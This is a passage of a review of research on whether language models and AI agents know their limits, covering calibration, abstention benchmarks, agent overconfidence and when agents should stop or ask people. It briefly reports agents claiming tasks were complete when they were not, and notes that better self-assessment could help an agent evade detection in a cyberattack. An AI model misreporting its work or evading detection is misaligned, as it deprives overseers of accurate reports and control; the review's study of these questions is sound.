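| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74%, 0.71 | 64%, 0.62 | 45%, 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64%, 0.69 | 65%, 0.65 | 44%, 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62%, 0.73 | 52%, 0.69 | 32%, 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 51%, 0.73 | 42%, 0.70 | 21%, 0.70 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 40%, 0.62 | 36%, 0.72 | 22%, 0.74 |

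Accuracy falls steeply from the top of the table to the bottom, but AUROC doesn't. On MMLU it even rises as the models get smaller. AUROC did depend on how the researchers measured confidence. When they added "None of the above" to a model's list of its own candidate answers and used the probability of that option in the confidence score, AUROC rose in 11 of 12 comparisons in the largest and smallest models, while accuracy hardly changed. Ministral's AUROC on MMLU, for example, rose from 0.55 to 0.68, a larger difference than that between any two models' best scores on that test.

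These results may make the smaller models look better than they are. Picking the best of nine methods after seeing the scores favors methods that scored well by luck, and the best method differed from model to model. When the researchers showed GPT-OSS-120B a single answer and asked whether that answer was right, it scored about 0.5 on all three tests, no better than chance, but its token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.74 on the medical questions. The model also marked all the models' answers, including its own, so marking errors could have affected the comparison.

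Equal AUROCs also don't necessarily mean equal self-knowledge. A weak model gets many questions wrong because they are far beyond it, and those errors may be easy to recognize. A strong model makes fewer such errors, so its remaining errors may be subtle misconceptions or even mistakes in the answer key. It would then need more self-knowledge to reach the same AUROC. On the other hand, in signal detection theory, a perfect self-assessor's AUROC rises with its ability, so if AUROC stays flat as ability rises, stronger models may be leaving more of their evidence unused. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

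Kapikiran and colleagues' conclusion that small models can produce confidence estimates "as reliable as bigger and more capable models" is true only of how well the estimates rank right answers above wrong ones. A small model still isn't a substitute for a large one, even if users discard its doubtful answers. Assuming that the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, Ministral would be right a little over 40% of the time if it answered only the fifth of the medical questions on which it was most confident. GPT-4.1 would be right 45% of the time if it answered every question, and about two-thirds of the time if it answered only its most confident fifth.

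Other studies disagree about the effect of size. According to Liu and colleagues, most work finds that larger models have better metacognition, but this work tested few models, which were either very small or commercial models of undisclosed size. They also describe a study by Sha and colleagues, which found that in some families of reasoning models, the smallest model was best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Sha and colleagues attribute this to the long working that larger models write, which improves the answers but seems to make them harder to assess. However, they tested only puzzles that involve manipulating digits.

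Differences in measurement probably explain part of the conflict. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), a review, makes this point about studies that ask models for their confidence and studies that infer it from probabilities. The effect can be large, as GPT-OSS-120B's discrimination ranged from useless to fairly good depending on the method. These comparisons show that better performance doesn't guarantee better discrimination. They don't show whether the newest models have improved, because none includes the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025.

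### When should a model decline?

Abstention is easier to observe than confidence, but researchers have to decide when it is appropriate. Griot and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on medical multiple-choice questions and made some of them impossible to answer properly by inventing medical concepts, writing malformed questions, or changing the answer options. The models did well on ordinary questions but consistently failed to recognize the limits of their knowledge, and answered confidently even when the correct option was missing. This may be less serious than it looks, because a student in an exam would also tend to assume that one of the options is right. But a doctor who asks about an invented drug needs to be told that it doesn't exist.

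*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of question, combining 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. Among the 20 models tested, larger models were hardly better at declining to answer. Additional training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training emphasizes.

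Many of these questions test whether a model notices a defect in the question rather than a gap in its own knowledge. For example, nobody can say how long a train journey takes if the question doesn't name the destination. A model could be good at noticing such defects and still invent the botanist's birthday, or the reverse.

Gaps in a model's own knowledge are the subject of a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Each question has an answer, so a model that declines is admitting that it doesn't know. The main measure of guessing is what the company calls the hallucination rate:

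$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 15. It gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 15 of the 30 questions it didn't get right, a rate of 50%.

Rates have fallen steeply at the leading companies since the benchmark appeared in November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Google's rate fell by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Gemini 4 Argon later reached 4%.

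Anthropic's rates also seem to have fallen. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' results, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% correctly and had a net score of 43, so it got about 24% wrong, or 73% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67, so it got 12% wrong, for a rate of about 57%. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy between the two editions, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. These figures also don't show whether OpenAI's models have become worse since September, when GPT-6 Astra took the old version of the test.

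On the current version, which has 3,000 questions, the rates of leading models differ enormously:

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

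Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) provides the OpenAI figures, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) provides those for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Carbon guessed more at high effort than at medium, perhaps because a longer search is more likely to turn up something that looks like an answer. Different settings could therefore explain part of the gap between companies, though probably not most of it. At the same setting, Carbon also guessed more than Argon, its weaker predecessor, so in this case the more capable model declined a smaller share of the questions it couldn't answer.

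A low rate shows that a model is reluctant to guess, but not that it can tell what it knows. A model that knows little can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, and one that declined them all would have a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that doesn't know much, has the third-lowest rate on the current version, at 8%. On the earlier version, an even smaller model that also knows little had the lowest rate, at 1%.

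GPT-6 Astra's results are better evidence of discrimination, because its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points while its guessing fell. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right would lose about 12 right answers if it declined 20 of the 100 at random. Astra's accuracy would probably have dropped if it had declined questions at random, unless it had also gained a lot of new knowledge. A researcher could check how well Astra chose by requiring it to answer the questions it had declined, much as Hampton required monkeys to take some of the memory tests. If Astra got nearly all of those questions wrong, it had been declining questions it couldn't answer.

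The rate also doesn't show how many wrong answers a user receives, because that depends on accuracy too. At a rate of 57%, Claude Fable 5.2 gives 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. A much weaker model that answers 20% of questions correctly and has a rate of 25% gives 20 wrong answers per 100.

Which model is better depends on how harmful a mistake is. Suppose a hypothetical model has Carbon's rate of 11% and answers 65 of 100 questions correctly, which means it gives about 4 wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Fable 5.2 scores higher, by 67 points to 61. If a wrong answer loses four points, the hypothetical model scores higher, by about 50 to 31.

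The companies may have reduced guessing partly because it now affects their models' rankings. Many older tests reward guessing, but Artificial Analysis gives the hallucination rate a weight of 5% in its overall index and accuracy on the same questions a weight of 10%. The models don't seem to have memorized the published questions, though, since scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

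Companies' own figures can be very different from independent ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later the same day (Fortune, 2026). It also changed the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI used a different measure from Artificial Analysis, so these numbers don't contradict the latter's 51% and 92%. The newer model did better on both measures, but comparing OpenAI's figure for one model with Artificial Analysis's figure for the other would be meaningless.

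### Better performance can reduce harm anyway

More accurate answers may leave users better off even if a model's self-assessment doesn't improve. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and flags half of its 40 errors as doubtful. The other 20 reach the user without a warning. If a new model gets 90 right and still flags half of its errors, only 5 reach the user without a warning. Even if it flagged none, that number would be 10, half as many as with the first model.

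Warnings become less useful, however, if discrimination stays the same while accuracy rises. Take an AUROC of 0.70, close to what Kapikiran and colleagues found, and assume bell curves as before. To flag half of its errors, a model must then also flag about 23% of its right answers:

| Per 100 questions | 60% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 20 | 5 |
| Right answers flagged | 14 | 21 |
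| Share of warnings that are justified | 59% | 20% |
| Errors not flagged | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that an unflagged answer is wrong | 30% | 7% |

With the more accurate model, four out of five warnings are false alarms. Users may well start to ignore them, and will then miss even the errors the model flagged. The model would need better discrimination just to keep its warnings as trustworthy as those of the less accurate model.

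Users also have good reason to check unflagged answers less often when fewer of them are wrong. If an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, checking it is worthwhile when the harm from a mistake would be more than about three times the effort of checking. At 7%, the harm would have to be about 15 times the effort. But users who check less often will miss some errors they used to catch.

The number of errors that do damage depends on all of these things:

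$$\text{Uncaught errors} = N\,(1 - a)(1 - f)(1 - c)$$

Here *N* is the number of questions people ask, *a* is the model's accuracy, *f* is the share of errors it flags (assuming users heed the warnings), and *c* is the share of unflagged errors that users catch by checking. With the 60% model, users who catch half of the unflagged errors are left with 10 uncaught errors per 100 questions. With the 90% model, users who catch only a tenth are left with 4.5. But if people ask the 90% model three times as many questions, they end up with 13.5 uncaught errors, more than the 10 they had with the 60% model.

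The formula also treats every error as equally serious, which becomes less realistic as people trust a model more. Someone who used the 60% model to settle arguments about films might use the 90% model to check the dose of a medicine. The 4.5 uncaught errors could then do more harm than the original 10.

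## Do AI agents know when to take on a task, stop or ask for help?

AI agents can usually tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance, but they overestimate their chances of success, and most can't tell partway through whether an attempt is failing. These mistakes can do more harm than a wrong answer in a chat, because an overconfident agent might use a day of computing on a repair that doesn't work, or delete files it should have kept. An agent has to decide whether to accept a task, whether to carry on, and when to ask a person for help. Each decision depends on the agent's estimate of its chance of success and on a threshold for acting on that estimate, and the agent can get either one wrong.

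### Accepting a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. In the first experiment, each model read 1,140 short programming tasks and estimated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. It attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning so that they would make their predictions before trying to solve the tasks.

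Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they were more likely to complete. More capable Llama and GPT models did no better than weaker ones. Only the Claude models became both less overconfident and better at predicting which tasks they would complete as they became more capable. But they started out worse, and most still predicted this less accurately, as measured by AUROC, than several of the Llama and GPT models.

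In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task. If it accepted, it earned a hypothetical dollar for a correct program and lost one for an incorrect program. Before each new offer, the model could see how its earlier contracts had turned out, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The model could solve half of the tasks. The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks.

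Out of 100 such offers, 50 are solvable, so a model that accepts them all earns 50 dollars, loses 50 and ends up with nothing. Suppose it accepts only the 50 offers it rates likeliest to succeed, and 35 of these are solvable. It then earns 35 dollars, loses 15 and keeps 20. Assuming bell curves as before, this model has an AUROC of about 0.77. The table shows what the same ratings would earn with other cut-offs, and what would happen if a failure cost four dollars:

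| Offers accepted | Solvable | Unsolvable | Profit if a failure costs $1 | Profit if a failure costs $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 50 | 50 | $0 | −$150 |
| Likeliest 80 | 46.6 | 33.4 | $13 | −$87 |
| Likeliest 50 | 35 | 15 | $20 | −$25 |
| Likeliest 20 | 16.6 | 3.4 | $13 | $3 |
| Likeliest 10 | 8.8 | 1.2 | $8 | $4 |

Discrimination is the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. If the model gives even the hardest tasks a 60% chance of success, it puts every offer above 50% and accepts them all, when it could have earned 20 dollars by using its ranking to choose among them. When a failure costs four dollars, an offer is worth accepting only if the chance of success is above 80%, and the model does best by accepting about a dozen.

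GPT 4.1 hardly changed its predictions or decisions over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective and was accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, so its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it earned more by changing its threshold for accepting offers, much as in the table. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also learned to earn much more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnets. No model became fully realistic, since all of them still predicted success on more than half of the tasks after nine contracts.

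Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their predictions. For each model, they looked for a confidence threshold above which it accepted offers and declined the rest, allowing the threshold to vary with how much money the model had made so far. These thresholds accounted for nearly all of the decisions, so the models acted roughly rationally given their confidence, which was too high.

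The thresholds also implied that the models were averse to risk. At the threshold *p*, accepting and declining are equally attractive, so

$$p \times \text{(value of gaining \$1)} = (1 - p) \times \text{(cost of losing \$1)}$$

If a model weighted gains and losses equally, *p* would be 50%. A threshold of 70% could mean that losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times as much as gaining one. It could also arise without any aversion to risk, if the model has learned from its failures that when it states 70%, the real chance is about 50%. Its choices would be the same in both cases, so the experiment, which treats the stated probability as the model's real estimate, can't distinguish the two explanations.

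The choice of tasks also made the contracts easier to judge than most real jobs. To give every model the same odds, the researchers used 271 tasks that all of the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. This left out tasks that some models could do and others couldn't, so a model could do well with a general sense of which tasks are hard.

Better judgment of this kind can also make an agent more dangerous. In a cyberattack, for example, each failed step could lead to detection, and an agent that knows which steps would fail could avoid them. Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfidence currently limits some of these risks, but that this could change quickly.

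Later studies have found overconfidence in newer models. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three leading models of late 2025 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that usually require changes to several files. Before any work began, a copy of each model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked newer open models for the same kind of estimate on two sets of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, but showed them only the task description.

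| Model | Study | Overconfidence before starting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Kaddour and colleagues | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kaddour and colleagues | 37 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Kaddour and colleagues | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | *Blind Spots* | 38 to 41 |
| Tmax-9B | *Blind Spots* | 22 to 24 |
| GLM-5.2 | *Blind Spots* | 13 to 15 |

Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 99% and succeeded on 22% of the tasks. The two studies used different tasks, so the table doesn't show that GLM-5.2 predicts its own success better than Claude Opus 4.5. In *Blind Spots*, each model's larger figure comes from the harder set. The models' predictions fell less on that set than their success rates did, as also happens on hard factual questions.

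An agent with a deadline must also estimate how long a task will take, and here agents can err in the opposite direction, by overestimating. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Claude Fable 5 predicted tasks would take 3.1 times as long as they did, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 9.9 times as long. These figures cover only tasks on which the agents did well, so giving up early doesn't explain the gap. An agent that overestimates this much could turn down a job it had plenty of time to finish.

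### Noticing that an attempt is failing

An agent's estimate of its chance of success might improve as it works, since it has seen more of the problem. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic nearly all of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing real faults in open-source software. On each task, a model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and it estimated its chance of success after every call.

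All of the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten model versions, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at telling successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first step. The Sonnet models got better at this at first and then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail, until it was hard to tell the two groups apart by confidence. Models that reason before acting did no better than the others.

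Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. The true success rate was 27%. The estimate fell about as much on attempts that succeeded as on attempts that failed, so the model went from overconfident to underconfident without getting better at telling which attempts would fail. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. These estimates came from a copy of the model that reviewed the unfinished work, while Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work. That may explain why confidence moved in opposite directions in the two studies.

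Agents often change direction, which makes an early estimate less useful. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed five open models as they searched the web for answers to hard questions. None of the confidence measures had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 nine-tenths of the way through. In one example, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four steps as it tried different searches. At the fifth step it opened the right man's page, and its confidence rose to 85%. A rule that stopped the agent when its confidence fell below 60% would have ended the search just before it found that page.

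On one of the three sets of questions, agents changed direction at least 8.5 times per attempt on average. An agent's confidence before its last change was almost unrelated to the result, but its confidence afterwards was a better predictor. The researchers got better results when they let the agent finish and restarted it if its final confidence was low than when they intervened during the attempt.

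A good AUROC can be misleading when the aim is to stop bad attempts. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same agent attempted two software repairs ten times each. The agent succeeded nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% risk, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. But within each task its AUROC is only 0.5, because it gives the attempts that fail the same risk as those that succeed.

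If the predictor shows that the second task is hard, an operator has good reason to give it to a stronger model or not to start it, but still doesn't know which of the ten attempts to abandon. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, early warning systems scored 0.50 to 0.55. In their simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping attempts early was worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93.

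Most of those warning systems watched the agent from outside or read its internal states, but agents' own estimates seem to have the same weakness. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small models in a simulated household. In the first few steps, the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.83 for telling hard tasks from easy ones, but only 0.61 for telling failing attempts from successful attempts at the same task. Over whole attempts, its AUROC for telling failing from successful attempts at the same task was 0.65. Counting the steps taken so far did better, at 0.75, presumably because longer attempts are more likely to fail.

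### When is it worth giving up?

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, propose a rule for stopping a model in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. Giving up is worth *r*, which might be 0.3 if a more expensive system can take over. If *V* is the chance that the final answer will be right, given everything the model has written so far, the model should stop as soon as

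$$V < r$$

They estimate *V* with a probe that reads the model's internal states at every token. Phi-3, a small model, solved only 16% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. When the rule abandoned 90% of its attempts, Phi-3 was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for other methods. A Qwen2.5 model's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. The rule beat methods that used only the question, so the written working must have contained additional information. Some of this may have been about how hard the problem was rather than how the attempt was going.

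The rule is not always the best one, because it ignores the value of waiting. Suppose giving up is worth 0.3 and the chance of success is now 25%, so the rule says to stop. Another page of working would show whether the model's approach is sound, and would change the chance to either 50% or zero, with equal probability. If the model writes that page, half the time it will carry on with a 50% chance, and half the time it will give up and get 0.3. On average this is worth

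$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.4$$

which is more than the 0.3 for stopping now. The extra page is worth writing unless it costs more than 0.1. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule does at least as well as a single check at a fixed point if attempts that look bad before that point never recover by then. This may be nearly true of a short calculation that begins with a mistake. It is much less plausible for agents that change direction eight times in one search.

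### Judging finished work

An agent that has finished can decide whether to submit its work, try again or ask someone to check it. Kaddour and colleagues gave a copy of each model the completed repair and asked for the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
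| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models tended to distinguish successes from failures better before a repair was written than after they had seen it. The differences are not significant with only 100 tasks, and GPT-5.2-Codex's score of 0.62 could plausibly be between 0.50 and 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair needed a technical name that it couldn't look up. It gave 82% after seeing neat code, but the code failed.

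Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points, at about twice the price. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered all the estimates by a similar amount. Anyone with a record of past results could have made the same adjustment for free. For the other two models, estimates fell further on failed repairs than on successful ones, but again the difference was not significant.

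Li and colleagues found much better judgment at the end of a task, when the web-searching agents' confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Much of the gap may arise because search answers are easier to check than software repairs. An agent looking for a headmaster can check a candidate against each clue in the question. A software repair has to pass tests that the agent hasn't seen, and Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers couldn't run the code. Agents also sometimes skip checks they could make. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise.

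Newer commercial models differ widely in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident on average and right about 82% of the time. Nearly all of its confidence ratings were above 90%, so they were little help in finding its mistakes. Claude Fable 5 was about 92% confident and 89% correct on the ordinary questions, and 88% confident and 81% correct when the evidence was harder to find.

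*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* also had agents rebuild computer programs and then score their own work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20% on average. Among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol overrated itself by 7 points, while Claude Opus 5 underrated itself by 11 to 15 points. The difference between generations may be partly due to a change in wording. The older models gave a score at the end of the task, while the newer ones answered a separate message asking how well they had done, which a model might take as a hint that something was wrong. On one large program, both newer models gave themselves around 70, when the true scores were 7 and 14.5.

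None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer studies also do not repeat the contract experiment, so it is unclear whether current models would choose jobs better.

### When should an agent ask a person?

Asking for help takes someone's time, while acting alone risks a mistake. If asking costs *c* and a mistake costs *m*, an agent with a chance *p* of being right loses (1 − *p*)*m* on average by acting. It should act alone when this is less than *c*, which means when

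$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{m}$$

If a mistake is four times as bad as asking for help, an agent should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) used this rule to study eight models from four families. They included Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5-mini but none of the leading models of late 2026. Each model predicted outcomes that the researchers already knew, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. It then chose either to act on its prediction or to pass the case to a person.

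The researchers gave the models a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that a certain pattern was right in 91% of cases. They varied this accuracy to find the threshold at which each model would defer half of the time. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, meaning that their trend lines predicted deferral more than half of the time even with a perfect hint. Larger models did not consistently have higher or lower thresholds. The models were given no information about costs in this part of the study, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But if a company replaced one model with another of similar accuracy, its staff might suddenly have far more cases to review, or almost none.

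A model's belief about its accuracy didn't predict its threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated that belief by removing the hint, measuring how often the model deferred, and finding the stated accuracy at which it had deferred equally often. By this measure, Mixtral 8x7B believed it was right 97% of the time, yet it was among the most cautious models. GPT-5-mini's belief was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was the least cautious. With only eight models, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

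This is consistent with the contract experiment, where each model's decisions followed its own confidence. A model may defer more often when it is less sure, while another model with the same confidence acts alone. Predicting what an agent will do at 80% confidence therefore also requires measuring its threshold for acting alone.

The models came closer to the right threshold when the prompt stated the penalties and they were allowed to reason. When the penalty for a mistake was four times the penalty for asking, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 87%, and Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 62% to 79%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation that weighs these penalties, and it almost always chose correctly, even on a kind of case missing from its training. However, the training taught the model only to use an estimate of its accuracy, which the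 hint supplied. Without the hint, the model made up a figure and chose correctly only about 84% of the time.

### The cost of asking too often

The burden on people also depends on how often agents ask for help. A person who has to break off other work and read up on a case every few minutes may save little time by using an agent. People may also check less carefully as requests pile up. For example, a reviewer might catch 90% of errors when an agent passes on 20 cases a day, which is nine errors if 10 of the cases contain one. If a more cautious agent passes on 100 cases with 15 errors, and the hurried reviewer catches only half, the reviewer catches seven or eight, fewer than before even though the agent asked for help with more of its mistakes.

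When many agents share the same reviewers, requests can also arrive faster than people can answer them:

$$\text{Load} = \frac{\text{agents} \times \text{requests per agent per hour} \times \text{minutes per request}}{60 \times \text{reviewers}}$$

If 100 agents each make one request an hour and each request takes a reviewer five minutes, ten reviewers have a load of 0.83 and can keep up. If something unusual makes every agent ask twice an hour, the load rises to 1.67. The backlog then grows by 400 minutes of work every hour, and after three hours a new request waits two hours for an answer.

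Waymo's driverless taxis ran into this problem in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

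Waymo told California's regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco reports that they stopped 1,593 times. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes.

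The engineer Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account mostly supports this, since the cars could often handle the lights and the trouble came from the number of requests. But Waymo doesn't say how many of the 7,000 crossings involved a request, or how often the remote worker told a car to wait, so we can't tell how many requests were unnecessary. The account also doesn't show whether a car requested help because it had estimated a high risk or because a rule required it to at some dark lights.

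Each request could have been sensible on its own. Suppose a mistake at a junction is 100 times as harmful as a brief call for help. A car should then call unless its confidence is above 99%, so it should call at 98%. When hundreds of cars are waiting and each blocks a street, a call might be ten times as harmful. The threshold then falls to 90%, and the same car should go. The car can't determine this from the junction in front of it, because the harm from a call depends on what the other cars are doing. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a center for the study of internet law, makes a related point about robotaxis that blocked one another. Clearing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car separately.

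ABC7 News reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights don't need to check with a person. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check during an emergency, when a flaw in how the cars handle dark lights would affect hundreds of them at once.

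Waymo's cars have also failed to stop when they should have. In 2026 California barred them from freeways after some drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

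## Is it self-knowledge or a general sense of what is hard?

When a language model rates its own confidence, it seems to rely mostly on a general sense of which questions are hard, such as those about obscure people's birthdays. That general sense would be enough to pass most of the tests described so far for whether a model knows its limits. Some experiments suggest that models have information about themselves that other models lack, but the effects are modest, depend on extra training or have simpler explanations.

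The difference matters when choosing between systems. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Both get the same 55 right and the same 15 wrong, and on the other 30, each gets 15 right that the other gets wrong. If both models give high confidence to the 55, low confidence to the 15 and middling confidence to the 30, each has an AUROC of 0.95. But if a company tried to send each question to the more confident model, the two would always tie, and the company would get about 70 right answers, about as many as from either model alone. If each model were more confident than the other on the 15 questions that only it could answer, the company would get 85.

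A general sense of difficulty also misleads a system whose abilities are unusual. A model trained on a pump manufacturer's repair manuals might be able to answer questions that nearly all other models get wrong, but it would decline them if it judged them by how hard they are in general. The opposite mistake, overconfidence, is more dangerous. If shrinking a model to run on a phone damaged its arithmetic, a model judging by the same standard would still confidently answer sums that most models get right, including ones it now gets wrong.

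### A shared scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for self-assessment specific to each model. They tested 20 models, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, scientific programming and two levels of mathematics. For each question, they asked the model whether it could answer correctly, yes or no, and separately checked whether it did. The general-knowledge questions came from SQuAD, a reading test, with the passages removed so that the models had to answer from memory.

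Moran and Whiting first asked how far the models agreed about which questions were hard. Counting matching answers would understate the agreement, because some models say yes more readily than others. Suppose a cautious model says no to 60 of 100 questions and a bold model says no to 20 of those 60 and yes to the rest of the 100. They give different answers to 40 questions, and an ordinary correlation between their answers is only about 0.4. But both could be ranking the questions in the same order and differ only in where they switch from yes to no. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which would be 1 in that case. It assumes that each answer depends on whether a hidden score passes a cut-off, and it estimates the correlation between the models' hidden scores.

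Moran and Whiting then applied factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying scales that could explain the correlations between the 20 models. If each model judged questions by its own strengths, it would take many scales to explain them. On SQuAD, a single scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the next accounted for far less. The models mostly rated the same questions as hard but differed in how readily they said yes. On the academic and legal questions, the first scale was weaker, and the confidence ratings had the equivalent of three or four scales. The mathematics and programming results showed no single scale, but they broke the method's statistical assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat them as exploratory.

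The models' actual results on SQuAD also followed one main scale, which accounted for about 68% of the variation, so a general sense of difficulty could in principle predict them well. But the two scales had a correlation of only 0.59. When Moran and Whiting left out questions on which more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the models succeeded or said yes, the correlation fell to 0.23. On the harder of the two mathematics sets, it fell from 0.43 to 0.08. Some of this drop is inevitable, since removing extreme cases weakens almost any correlation. Still, the drop suggests that the models' shared sense of difficulty mainly helps them spot questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong.

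### Does the more confident model do better?

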